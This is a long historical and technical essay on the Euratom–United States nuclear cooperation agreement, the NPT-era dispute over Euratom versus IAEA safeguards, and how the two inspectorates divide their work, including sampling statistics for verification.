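Euratom and the United States' *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* settled the dispute over reprocessing by giving consent in advance. Each side lists the plants in its peaceful nuclear programme, and American material may be reprocessed in any of them. Either side can change its list by notifying the other, which must acknowledge the notice within thirty days and may only confirm receipt. If the United States suspends its consent for reasons less serious than those the agreement sets out, Euratom may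 end cooperation.

The United States thus obtained the right that the 1978 Act required, but exercised most of it on signing by consenting to a whole programme. It therefore cannot judge particular shipments or plants, but it now has a legal ground to object in a grave crisis, which it lacked before. Material that enters Europe from elsewhere can still need separate approval. In May 2025, for example, the Department of Energy (2025) gave notice of a proposal to let Australia send material subject to American conditions to France for reprocessing.

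The agreement accepts Euratom's safeguards together with those of the IAEA, which had by then concluded its own agreements covering the Community's members. It does not bring back American inspectors. If any of the IAEA agreements stops applying, the Community must make a new one that is equally effective and covers as much. If that is impossible, it must assure the United States that its own safeguards meet the same standard. If Euratom cannot apply such safeguards either, the two sides must set up other arrangements at once. The text does not specify whose inspectors would carry them out.

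If the IAEA withdrew, the United States would again have to rely on Euratom's assurance that its inspections were good enough, as it did in 1958. It would not even have the promise of verification made in the letters of June 1958, which the new safeguards article omits. The clause for European material in the United States is stricter. If IAEA safeguards lapse there and the Americans cannot obtain a new agreement with the agency, the two sides go straight to joint arrangements. An American assurance is not enough, presumably because the United States has no regional inspectorate to support it.

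Euratom and the United States also closed two gaps in the 1958 text. The rules on safeguards and peaceful use now continue after the agreement ends, and they apply to material left over from the earlier agreements. The United States can demand the return of its material if the Community, or a member without nuclear weapons, explodes a nuclear device. For France and Britain, this right applies only if they use material covered by the agreement in the explosion. This mattered because France was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific when the agreement was signed. Before removing any material, the United States would have to pay its market value and the costs of removal.

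It became legally harder for the United States to stop supply. In 1958 it needed only to be dissatisfied with the safeguards. Under the 1995 agreement there must be a material violation, and before acting the United States must consult, consider whether the breach was deliberate, weigh the effect on security of supply and allow time for a remedy. The agreement also treats preventing agreed nuclear trade as a material violation, so an American government that cut off fuel on a suspicion it could not prove might itself be in breach.

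### After April 2026

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026. It renews for five years at a time unless either side gives six months' written notice, which meant by October 2025. Neither side is known to have given notice, and the agreement therefore runs until April 2031. The renewal needed no new text or vote in Congress, and seems to have happened without an announcement.

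Official lists can make the agreement look as if it has lapsed. Kerr and Nikitin's September 2026 survey still gives April 2026 as its expiry date, next to a note that it renews automatically. The survey does the same for the agreements with Morocco and Turkey, whose initial terms ended in 2021 and 2023. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, last updated in July 2025, lists both of those as in force and gives Euratom's the same "rolling 5-year extensions". The Euratom agreement no longer covers Britain, which left Euratom and has had its own agreement with the United States since 31 December 2020. Either side can next give notice in the autumn of 2030.

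## The dispute over equivalence with IAEA safeguards, 1958 to 1977

The 1958 agreement provided for consultations on a role for the IAEA, but Euratom did not start them. At first it could point out that the agency had no inspectors, but by the early 1960s the agency had them. Kimminich (1973), in *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie*, dates the agency's first safeguards rules to 1961 and its first inspections, in Norway and Finland, to 1962. By the spring of 1969 the agency had 40 safeguards agreements with 30 states.

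The Soviet Union had also stopped obstructing the agency and, according to Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), fully supported the expanded safeguards system of 1965. This made the agency less attractive to some Europeans. In November 1964 Francis Perrin, the French High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, told Seaborg that France opposed IAEA safeguards because the inspectors might come from "any country, like Russia".

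While the dispute concerned only American fuel, Euratom had to satisfy only the United States, and the State Department was satisfied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave many more states outside Euratom an interest in its safeguards, because states that gave up nuclear weapons would want to know that their neighbours had given them up too.

### West Germany and the word "equivalent"

Washington and Moscow negotiated the treaty mainly in Geneva, where they jointly chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee. The Six had little say there. Bunn (2006), a lawyer on the American delegation, explains in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that France left its seat empty and that Italy was the only other Community member on the committee. The other four had to make their case through NATO or in their own capitals.

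Under the American draft of August 1965, the parties would only have had to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an "equivalent" international system, which meant Euratom. Timerbaev blames the weak wording on America's allies, especially Britain and Italy. The AEC, which had wanted outside inspection in 1958, now wanted a binding duty, and this time it had support in Congress. The first Soviet draft, a month later, contained nothing on inspection.

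In September 1966 the head of the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, I. D. Morokhov, told Seaborg that West Germany was Moscow's main concern. If the United States could bring West German reactors under IAEA inspection, he said, the Soviet Union would have to do the same in Eastern Europe. Fischer remarks that this offer seems not to have pleased Moscow's allies much. By December Seaborg believed that the Soviets would accept compulsory inspection if none of it took place in the Soviet Union and the treaty did not treat Euratom as the IAEA's equal.

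West Germany was already subject to arms inspection by the Western European Union, a defence pact. An office of the union checked whether the country was keeping its 1954 promise not to build nuclear weapons on its soil. But the office inspected finished weapons and components, not how plants handled plutonium, and it too was made up of allies.

In November 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged short drafts. The Soviet draft put the peaceful nuclear activities of every state without nuclear weapons under IAEA safeguards. The American draft required international safeguards but did not specify whose.

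Timerbaev also reports that Swidbert Schnippenkötter, a West German disarmament negotiator, told officials in Bonn in February 1967 that he preferred a treaty with no article on safeguards. If there had to be one, he wanted the same rules for the civil industries of the nuclear powers, support for Euratom, and automatic instruments in place of inspectors as far as possible. The Soviets suspected that Bonn was using Euratom to block the treaty. Bunn gives this some support, since he lists among West German and Italian doubts whether to give up the right to nuclear weapons for good. Timerbaev and Bunn were in effect on the other side of the negotiations from the Germans, and were not neutral witnesses. Still, if Schnippenkötter had only wanted to protect Euratom, he would have had less reason to want the whole article dropped.

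By April, according to a summary of Hughes (1967), *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary*, Moscow was insisting that the article name only the IAEA, while West Germany and other Euratom members were resisting IAEA inspection in Western Europe.

### The case for equivalence

Euratom's defenders could point out that it had stronger legal powers over companies than the IAEA. It also covered its members' whole civil nuclear industry, whereas the IAEA could inspect only what a government had submitted to it. For these reasons, Kimminich, a law professor at Regensburg, thought it wrong to treat the two as equivalent and considered Euratom's controls stricter.

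Euratom's inspectors also came from several countries, some of which had good reason to watch West Germany closely. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he did not doubt Euratom's safeguards would prevent abuse.

The cost of duplication worried industry. If the five members without nuclear weapons simply joined the treaty, their plants would face two sets of similarly intensive inspections, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would have no obligations to the IAEA. According to Scheinman, the industrial states without weapons accepted the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear powers in military matters but not in commerce. They were anxious about trade secrets and how often inspectors might come.

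There was also a legal difficulty, which William Foster, the head of the American delegation, raised with the Soviets on 26 August 1967. According to a declassified American history of the talks, released by the U.S. Department of State, he argued that Euratom owned all the fissionable material its members used for peaceful purposes. It also had four facilities that even host-country officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent. An agreement signed by the governments alone might therefore leave gaps. This was a good reason to include Euratom in the arrangement, but not to let it replace the IAEA.

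The argument from legal powers was the best of these, but it depended on the Commission's readiness to use those powers against a large member state. France decided that the Euratom treaty's chapter on fuel supply had lapsed at the start of 1965. It stopped reporting investments and traded nuclear fuel without going through the Community's supply agency. The Commission did not sue until March 1971. It won that December, almost seven years after the breach began. The case concerned supply, not inspection, but an equally slow response to a safeguards breach could have given a government years to continue it. The inspectorate was also small, with 60 people in 1971 for about 360 plants, which held some 12,500 tonnes of natural uranium, 15 tonnes of enriched uranium and a tonne of plutonium.

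### The case against it

Foster put the main objection to President Johnson in December 1966. He thought Euratom's procedures promising, but he said the Soviets would never accept them because they amounted to allies inspecting allies. The objection applied even if the inspectors were competent and honest. If Euratom had announced that all West German plutonium was accounted for, the Soviets could not have verified it, since they could not visit the plants, read the reports or question the staff. Even the AEC, a friendly supplier to Euratom, had been unable to see the inspection reports. The Soviet Union had some basis for judging the IAEA's reports, because it had a seat on the agency's Board, had helped to write its rules and had nationals on its staff.

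Other regions might demand the same privilege, as Cole had warned in 1958. Rusk feared that groups of states would form small "families" that inspected themselves and kept outsiders away. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, imagined a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". Rusk said the problem was how to convince 120 other countries, and admitted that Washington had no answer yet.

Euratom's members could not answer this objection well by claiming equivalence, because they were claiming a right that they would have been alarmed to see anyone else use. West Germany would hardly have trusted a Soviet-bloc inspectorate's reports on reactors in East Germany, however strong the inspectorate's legal powers. The Soviet Union was not asking for such an arrangement, since it was prepared to open its allies to IAEA inspection.

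States outside both blocs wanted a single set of rules. In the Geneva committee, the Swedish and Egyptian delegates called for uniform, compulsory safeguards, and Japan objected to letting Euratom inspect itself. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, writes that Euratom's privilege burdened the agency for many years.

The Soviet appeal to equal treatment was selective, however, because Moscow refused inspection of its own civil reactors. The Italians protested that their constitution did not allow treaties that imposed obligations without adequate return. Canada had raised the same complaint about discrimination, but was willing to drop it if Washington and London publicly agreed to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities, as both later offered to do. These offers partly answered the objection about fairness, but did not give anyone a way to check West Germany.

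### The "guillotine"

On 24 March 1967 Foster gave the Soviets an American draft that would have phased in IAEA involvement. States already under another international safeguards system would help the agency verify that that system worked. The agency and these states would have three years to agree on how to do this. If they did not agree, IAEA safeguards would apply in full.

Europeans called this the guillotine clause. It would have strongly favoured the IAEA in negotiations, because the agency could have refused every proposal for three years and then gained full inspection rights. The West German coalition government rejected the draft, although Willy Brandt, its foreign minister, thought it acceptable.

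The idea of verifying Euratom's system survived. Bunn credits it to Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), who compared Euratom's inspectors to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's to outside accountants who check the books. Some experts from Euratom countries were interested, while others opposed it. The comparison did not specify how much the IAEA would be allowed to see. In 1964, the AEC had been allowed to read only the Euratom inspectors' manual.

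### "Individually or together with other States"

In the spring and summer of 1967, two American and two Soviet junior negotiators found a way out in informal meetings, sometimes on walks above Lake Geneva, though they had no authority to look for one. In a cable car near Montreux, Timerbaev suggested to Bunn that states might accept IAEA safeguards either individually or as a group. One of Timerbaev's colleagues had noticed a precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone and allowed "multilateral or bilateral" agreements with the agency.

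Bunn wrote a draft around the idea, and the Soviets amended it. Neither side's instructions permitted this, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. Foster privately told Rusk the truth, but the false report to Washington probably explains why ACDA's secret history treats the text that Ambassador Alexei Roshchin handed over on 1 September as a Soviet compromise.

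The compromise required every state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but allowed them to negotiate the terms "individually or together with other States". The Soviets did not have to name Euratom in the treaty, and the Americans could assure their allies that Euratom might negotiate for its members. When the Americans raised the subject again on 22 September, Roshchin warned that an attempt to introduce Euratom would endanger the whole project.

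The West German and Italian governments were not reassured. The West German ambassador to NATO objected that Euratom was a supranational body, so an agreement with it was not an agreement with a group of states. He also thought the text left out verification of Euratom's system and would simply replace that system with IAEA inspection. The Italian ambassador wanted the text to include the word "equivalence" and allow five years for negotiations. A senior Italian official told the Americans that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy the European Community.

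The European Commission (1967) noted in a memorandum to the member governments, dated 13 September, that the American and Soviet positions were converging. In a note to the Council that month, it concluded that the Community was competent to negotiate with the IAEA. American officials read one French sentence as a refusal to conclude any agreement at all, until their Geneva delegation pointed out that it might only rule out "just any sort of agreement".

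The Commission's opening position was that the IAEA could verify Euratom's work no more closely than the United States did for the material it supplied. The United States had accepted this arrangement from an ally, but it would have given the IAEA little more than an explanation of Euratom's methods. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) saw "virtually no chance" of an agreement on those terms.

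The British were the most relaxed of the allies. Their ambassador told NATO that the ambiguity might be an advantage, because Moscow could tolerate an interpretation that it would never accept in the treaty itself. He added that Euratom's potential supporters had a majority on the IAEA's Board, which would settle the details. His assessment proved fairly accurate.

On 5 October Robert Schaetzel, the American ambassador to the Communities, gave the Commission an aide-memoire in favour of the Soviet text. Schaetzel had drafted the State Department's letters on Euratom in 1958 and had argued that Europe could not accept outside inspectors, but the treaty he now recommended would bring them in. According to the archive's summary of Schaetzel (1967), *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*, he believed the text would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate together and would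 permit a satisfactory form of verification.

### The final article and the remaining deadline

Washington and Moscow presented the agreed safeguards article on 18 January 1968. It kept the phrase about other states and added that the safeguards would be those "set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA. It dropped a sentence from the September draft that had extended safeguards procedures to facilities as such, so the procedures would follow the nuclear material. This change addressed a complaint from Germany, Italy and Japan.

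The article still required states to begin negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the date they ratified if that was later. Their agreements had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. A state that missed the deadline would have broken the treaty, but the article did not give IAEA inspectors an automatic right to enter its plants.

In September 1967, Foster had noticed another loophole. Euratom's members could begin talks with the IAEA whenever they liked and withhold ratification if the talks became "sticky". The members did this, and the Commission advised them to sign only on the understanding that they would ratify once an agreement with the IAEA had secured Euratom's system.

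Kimminich lists the Community's main conditions for that agreement:

- Euratom's controls would continue in full in every member state.
- Safeguards under the NPT would apply to nuclear material and not to industrial or research plants as such.
- IAEA inspection would not replace Euratom's.
- The IAEA would limit itself to verifying Euratom's controls.

West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969 with a similar declaration. West Germany assumed that the IAEA and Euratom would reach an agreement based on verification, and that this would not harm the Community's political, economic or scientific work.

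Delay was also risky for the Europeans. Article III also forbade parties to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the required safeguards covered it. Some European lawyers feared that, if the talks with the IAEA failed, the United States would have to break either the NPT or its supply agreement with Euratom, and would choose to break the supply agreement. Kimminich called this a hidden guillotine over the European industry. The threat was less certain to take effect than the clause of March 1967, because Washington itself would have had to stop supplying fuel, which it had always been reluctant to do.

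### How the model agreement helped Euratom

The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and the IAEA began to write a model safeguards agreement for all the treaty's non-nuclear parties. West Germany took part in the drafting although it had not ratified the treaty. Bunn thinks the Euratom members' refusal to ratify gave them enough leverage to protect their position in the model, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153.

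The IAEA's Statute gave inspectors broad access, but the model confined routine inspections to "strategic points" agreed in advance, where material could be measured as it moved through a plant. Inspectors could request a special inspection with more access if routine visits did not give them what they needed. Scheinman attributes these limits to the industrial states' worries about intrusion and trade secrets. The limits applied to every country that used the model, so to bring West Germany, Japan and the others into the treaty, the agency accepted narrower routine access far beyond Western Europe. Iraq later exploited the focus of routine inspections on declared material.

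The model also called for each state to run its own accounting and control system, which the IAEA would check. This solved much of Euratom's problem, because its inspectorate could take the place of a national system without anyone having to call it the IAEA's equal.

The member governments did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate until 20 September 1971, after a struggle over France, which belonged to Euratom but rejected the NPT. In 1967 the French foreign minister had told the Americans that Euratom could not act without France and that France would not take part. A French atomic official in Vienna, however, had said that France would not object once the treaty was signed. Talks opened on 9 November 1971. The seven members without nuclear weapons, now including Denmark and Ireland, signed the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973. It came into force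 in 1977.

### The bargain in INFCIRC/193

The IAEA (1973) published the settlement as *The Text of the Agreement*, under the number INFCIRC/193. Under the central bargain in Article 3, Euratom continues to apply its own safeguards and cooperates with the agency to establish that nobody has diverted material to nuclear explosives. The agency's verification of Euratom's findings must include "independent measurements and observations" and take account of how effective Euratom's system is.

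In the earlier example, the fuel factory's books show 1,010 kilograms of plutonium and its staff find 1,008. Under INFCIRC/193, an IAEA inspector, unlike the American visitors of 1964, may examine the factory's records, weigh the plutonium, check the scales and obtain duplicate samples for analysis. The agency then states its own figure for the missing plutonium and how accurate that figure is.

The IAEA should make full use of Euratom's system, and may inspect less where Euratom reports promptly and its figures agree with the agency's own. This gives Euratom a practical reason to work well, but the agency keeps the right to reach its own conclusion however well Euratom performs. The agreement also caps routine inspection. For a plutonium plant, the yearly maximum in person-days is thirty times the square root of the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms.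 A plant with about 1,000 kilograms in stock could receive some 950 person-days a year, nearly enough to keep three inspectors there every day.

The agency's Board may report to the Security Council without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency cannot verify that none has taken place. It must first give the Community or the state a chance to offer reassurance.

Euratom gave up its claim that its own assurances were enough and admitted IAEA inspectors to civil plants in all seven states. In return, it kept its whole safeguards system, and the IAEA had to deal with the seven states through Euratom. Euratom could also reject individual inspectors. If repeated refusals obstructed inspection, the IAEA could only refer the matter to its Board. A separate protocol set out how the two inspectorates would work together.

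The IAEA obtained most of its model agreement and the right to judge for itself, but it had to accept a second inspectorate, which no ordinary state could offer, between itself and the operators. Kimminich emphasised that the agency merely verified the results of Euratom's work. That describes the wording fairly but understates the importance of the agency's right to measure, without which it would only have been auditing Euratom's paperwork.

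Moscow obtained IAEA inspection of West Germany, its main aim since 1966. It did not obtain the inspectors' data, because the agency may not pass them to any government, although it may give specific information to its Board. Moscow had to rely on the agency's conclusion, as everyone else did, but the people who reached that conclusion no longer worked for the bloc under inspection.

The INFCIRC/193 agreement would not have caught the *Scheersberg A*, because the ship's cargo was ore concentrate. The agreement's full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. At earlier stages, Euratom must report certain imports and exports, but not a shipment from Belgium to Italy.

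### France

INFCIRC/193 defines "States" as the Community's members without nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to France. The Soviets had accepted France's exemption early on. According to Bunn, they treated France as a nuclear-weapon state, so they did not have to argue for inspections there, an argument others could have used to call for inspections in the Soviet Union. They also assured the Americans that the IAEA would not inspect a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble.

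France's partners found the exemption more troubling. The Italians feared that nuclear companies would invest in France to avoid IAEA inspection. The West Germans worried that if the treaty broke up Euratom, France would be free of all inspection. Their concern was a sound argument for keeping Euratom, whose inspectors continued to inspect French civil material after 1977.

The IAEA's usual right to identify and measure material before it leaves a country does not extend to shipments within the Community, even when they go to France. A West German company could therefore send plutonium to a French plant, where it would be outside the agreement, without the agency being able to check it before it left.

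Britain, the Community's other nuclear power, reached a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976 (cited in *BREXATOM*, 2019). Britain offered the agency all its civil plants. Scheinman notes that France later offered only specific facilities.

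## How Euratom and the IAEA divide the inspections

Under the 1973 settlement, Euratom kept its inspectorate, and the IAEA could check Euratom's findings with its own measurements. Neither side wanted two full sets of inspectors in every plant, so they attached a 25-article protocol that divided the work. The protocol is printed with the main agreement in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973). The agreement originally covered seven states and now covers 26, every current EU member except France, according to a draft regulation published by the Council of the EU.

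### Reports and inspection plans

Operators send their figures to Euratom, not to the IAEA. Euratom checks the figures and keeps central accounts for the whole Community. It then sends the IAEA a report of changes in stock each month, and a material balance and list of items after each physical inventory. A company that wants to deceive the IAEA therefore has to get its figures past Euratom first. But if Euratom itself altered a figure, the IAEA could discover it only by going to the plant and comparing the report with the operator's records.

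The two bodies examine each plant's design together. Euratom may ask to keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises, where IAEA staff can study them but not take them away.

Euratom and the IAEA also agree how many days each will spend inspecting a plant. In normal conditions, the IAEA's figure is a maximum, and the general cap in the main agreement applies as well. The maximum holds only as long as Euratom delivers its reports and carries out its own share of the inspections, so Euratom would weaken its claim to light IAEA inspection if it neglected a plant. A Liaison Committee of the two bodies, which meets at least once a year, handles complaints about such failures. It can propose a higher figure but cannot impose one.

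### Observation and joint teams

Under the protocol, IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and simply observe whenever that is enough for their purpose. Euratom tells them beforehand how many items of each type it will inspect, so that they can decide whether to attend. They may do more than observe only if the arrangements for the plant provide for it, or if the need is essential and urgent and they could not have foreseen it.

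Suppose a Euratom inspector is testing cans of plutonium with a radiation counter. An IAEA inspector watching him can see that the number on the can matches the list and that he writes down the counter's reading, but she cannot see whether the counter is accurate. The protocol therefore requires the two bodies to agree on how to check the reference standards used for calibration. The IAEA had more independence with chemical samples, because it took its own and analysed them in its own laboratory.

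Euratom also has to hand over its working papers from inspections that the IAEA attended, and its inspection reports from all the others. In 1964 Euratom had refused to let the AEC read such reports. The IAEA thus obtained more from Euratom than the United States had, even though several Community governments had tried to keep the IAEA out.

The protocol does not mention joint teams. The two bodies devised them later for some plants, where their inspectors took measurements together. *Safeguards in the European Union*, written in 1995 by Thorstensen and Chitumbo of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives two examples from factories making mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Joint work made sense at such plants because they handle plutonium as loose powder, which is hard to measure and easy to use in a weapon.

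### How many items to re-check

The IAEA can check Euratom's findings without measuring everything again. Euratom might report, for example, that a store holds 500 full cans, each containing 1.6 kilograms of plutonium. To take eight kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, someone would have to empty five cans and refill them with something else. An IAEA inspector who tests cans at random needs to find only one of the five, because a single false can is enough to start an investigation.

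If she tests n cans out of N, the chance that her sample leaves out any particular false can is 1 − n/N. The chance that it leaves out all d false cans is about (1 − n/N)^d. Call the risk she is willing to accept β. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the usual rule:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If there are 500 cans, five of them false, and the accepted risk is 10 per cent, she must test about 185 cans. The fifth root of 0.1 is 0.631, and 500 × 0.369 is about 185. The formula is slightly cautious because it treats the false cans as independent. If one of them is outside her sample, each of the others is slightly more likely to be in it. An exact calculation gives 184.

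The answer depends heavily on how many cans the thief has to falsify:

| False cans among 500 | Cans to test for a 90 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 450 |
| 2 | 342 |
| 5 | 185 |
| 10 | 103 |
| 50 | 23 |

Large containers therefore make inspection harder, because a thief needs to empty only a few of them. If the same 800 kilograms were in 5,000 small cans of 160 grams each, the thief would have to empty 50, and the inspector would have to test about 225. That is about 40 more tests for ten times as many cans.

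A clever thief would leave the 500 large cans in place and take 160 grams from each of 50 of them. A sample of 23 would then probably include one of those 50, but the inspector would have to detect a shortage of only a tenth. She might use a quick test on many cans to find empty ones, and a precise test on a few to find small shortages.

The rule assumes that the choice of cans is random and that the test never misses a false one. Someone in the store who could predict the sample would falsify other cans, and the 185 tests would find nothing. Euratom's advance notice to the IAEA is harmless in this respect only if the inspectors pick the individual items afterwards. If the test detects a false can only 80 per cent of the time, the inspector has to divide the sample size by 0.8, which raises it from 185 to about 231. If it detects one less than about 37 per cent of the time, she cannot reach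 a 90 per cent chance of detection even by testing every can once.

The protocol weakened the second check because the IAEA normally had to take its samples from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom, and when it observed, it saw only the items that Euratom tested. If a store holds five false cans and both bodies test the same 185 cans, the formula gives a 10 per cent chance that they miss all five, the same as if only one body had tested. If each body drew its own random sample of 185, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. Sharing the sample spared the operator from opening a second set of cans, but it meant that the IAEA was mostly checking Euratom's honesty and instruments and added little to the search for false cans.

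### Two inspectorates for one job

Howlett (1990), in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice*, describes a long contest over which body had primary responsibility for safeguards in Western Europe. Both made forceful claims and were reluctant to concede much, though neither wanted to appear to undermine the NPT. The contest was hard to settle because any work the IAEA did itself implied that Euratom's was not enough, but relying on Euratom weakened a conclusion that the IAEA had to defend to its own members.

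In practice, both Euratom and the IAEA sent inspectors. In 1990–91 the IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year on inspections under the agreement, and fuel factories accounted for 60 per cent of the two bodies' inspection effort. One mixed-oxide factory took 650 of the IAEA's person-days and another about 410. A German factory that made low-enriched uranium fuel took 450. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these extreme cases and say the plants received far more inspection than they needed.

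The German figure is the strangest, because the IAEA spent more time at this low-enriched uranium factory than at one of the plutonium plants. Low-enriched uranium is much less sensitive than plutonium, and the IAEA inspected the factory under the observation regime, which was supposed to save labour. The cap in the main agreement was too high to prevent this kind of waste.

The laboratories also duplicated work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Community for analysis. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, and judge that about half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems for the same purpose.

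### The New Partnership Approach

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended the following April ending both observation and joint teams. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed an agreement to do so on 28 April 1992. They called it the New Partnership Approach.

The arrangement's main rule was "one job, one person". One inspector would now count fuel that two had counted before, and quality checks would allow the other organisation to rely on the result. The two organisations would use the same instruments and methods, share laboratory capacity, and cooperate on research and training, but each would still draw its own conclusions.

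Blix knew that governments outside Europe might object. In June 1992 he told the IAEA's Board that he expected members to accept a genuine partnership, but not to let the agency delegate its tasks. The agency had to have access to all the information it needed and reach its conclusions independently.

At ordinary power reactors, inspectors verified the full inventory once a year and made three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, which a single inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA could carry out. A Euratom inspector could also install and remove the sealed cameras, which carried devices that recorded where each camera had been. Staff of both bodies then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

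A whole quarter of the year could pass without anyone from the IAEA entering the reactor building. This was partnership rather than delegation only if the IAEA could trust the camera, and in 1995 engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems. The risk was acceptable at these reactors because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that are hard to remove unseen. But the IAEA had in effect delegated some of the visits to Euratom, and it kept its independence mainly through the equipment and the annual inventory.

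The IAEA's effort fell sharply:

| Place | Earlier regime | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide factory | Joint team | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide factory | Joint team | 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 planned |
| German uranium fuel factory | Observation | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the agreement | Both | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The new approach explains only part of the 60 per cent fall. Two large plants shut down in the same period, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effects. The three factories account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, but 320 of those came from a mixed-oxide factory that was not fully operating at the time. The uranium factory is the best evidence that the old system was wasteful, because the two officials attribute its 86 per cent reduction to fewer visits and smaller teams. They had reason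 to present their own organisation's reform well, but a cut of that size would be hard to explain if most of the earlier visits had been necessary.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo say the remaining inspections still met all the IAEA's criteria, but they give no estimate of any change in the chance of detecting a diversion. Some of the labour saved went to safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

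### Undeclared activity

Both inspectorates still checked declared material against the accounts, a method that had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gave it wider rights and is distinct from the 1973 protocol on working methods. Södersten records that all Euratom's member states signed their version in 1998 and that it came into force in 2004.

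A state with an Additional Protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges. IAEA inspectors can visit, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. A state would struggle to explain even a few particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant it had declared as handling only natural uranium.

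Euratom is poorly placed to do this work. Its authority is strongest over companies that hold nuclear material, and a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has no uranium does not send accounting reports to Euratom's safeguards office in Luxembourg. Södersten writes that the IAEA focuses on states and Euratom on operators. The Additional Protocol thus gave the IAEA a task in Europe that did not duplicate Euratom's.

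It also brought national governments back into the reporting, so Euratom was no longer the only channel between the IAEA and the Community. When Södersten wrote in 2018, eleven states had asked the European Commission to collect the new information for them. Others, including Austria, Finland and Sweden, sent some of it directly to the IAEA and remained responsible for its accuracy. France also sent its information directly.

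In 2010 Euratom and the IAEA agreed to apply integrated safeguards across the EU. Under this system the IAEA reduces routine inspection in a country once it has found no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states worldwide and was still evaluating another 63.

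The reasoning behind the reduction is sound, provided the IAEA can rule out a secret reprocessing plant. Spent fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker without such a plant, so inspectors who are confident that none exists can check spent fuel less often. But if the IAEA were wrong about the plant, it would also be checking the spent fuel too seldom.

### The present division of work

Euratom and the IAEA now do different things, and overlap mainly in the plants of the 26 states without nuclear weapons. This division is little like the equality Euratom sought in the 1960s.

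| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' accounts | Collects and checks them | Receives them through Euratom and verifies them at plants |
| Routine inspections in the 26 states | Inspects under its own powers | Takes part in some, at a reduced rate under integrated safeguards |
| Undeclared activities | Collects declarations for some states | Evaluates declarations and visits sites |
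| Civil material in France | Inspects all of it | Inspects only what France has offered |
| Conditions set by foreign suppliers | Checks that operators respect them | Has no general duty to check them |
| Response to a breach | Can sanction the operator | Can report the state to the Security Council |

The IAEA now works largely through equipment. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. It also verified more than 24,000 seals, about eight for every visit, and collected nearly 1,000 samples. These worldwide totals cover 191 states. Euratom made 1,167 inspections in the Community alone in 2016, though the two bodies may not count visits in the same way.

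Euratom has been slower to report its results. The European Commission (2024) adopted its safeguards report for 2020 and 2021 in November 2023, nearly two years after the period it covered. That report and the one drafted for 2022 found no evidence that nuclear material had been diverted from its intended use, and concluded that the Community had complied with its international agreements. Such late conclusions may be enough for legal purposes, but they are of little use to a supplier with a current suspicion, who would have to ask Euratom directly.

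France is the major exception to inspection by both Euratom and the IAEA. Södersten notes that a substantial part of Euratom's safeguards budget has gone to the reprocessing plants at La Hague and, until Britain left, Sellafield. La Hague separates plutonium on an industrial scale, as Sellafield did until 2022. The IAEA has no general duty to inspect either plant because both are in nuclear-weapon states. It therefore inspects least at the sites where the Community has handled most of its separated plutonium, and foreign suppliers whose fuel goes to La Hague depend chiefly on Euratom's inspections.

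### What the second inspectorate costs and adds

The IAEA's share of the work is small. Under the 1973 agreement, an inspector's year is 300 person-days, so the 3,000 days of 1990–91 came to ten inspector-years and the later 1,200 to four. Travel, laboratory work and evaluation would add a good deal to that, but the total is still modest beside Euratom's inspectorate, which employed 161 inspectors in 2014. The IAEA can do so little because Euratom collects the accounts, plans most of the inspections and does much of the counting.

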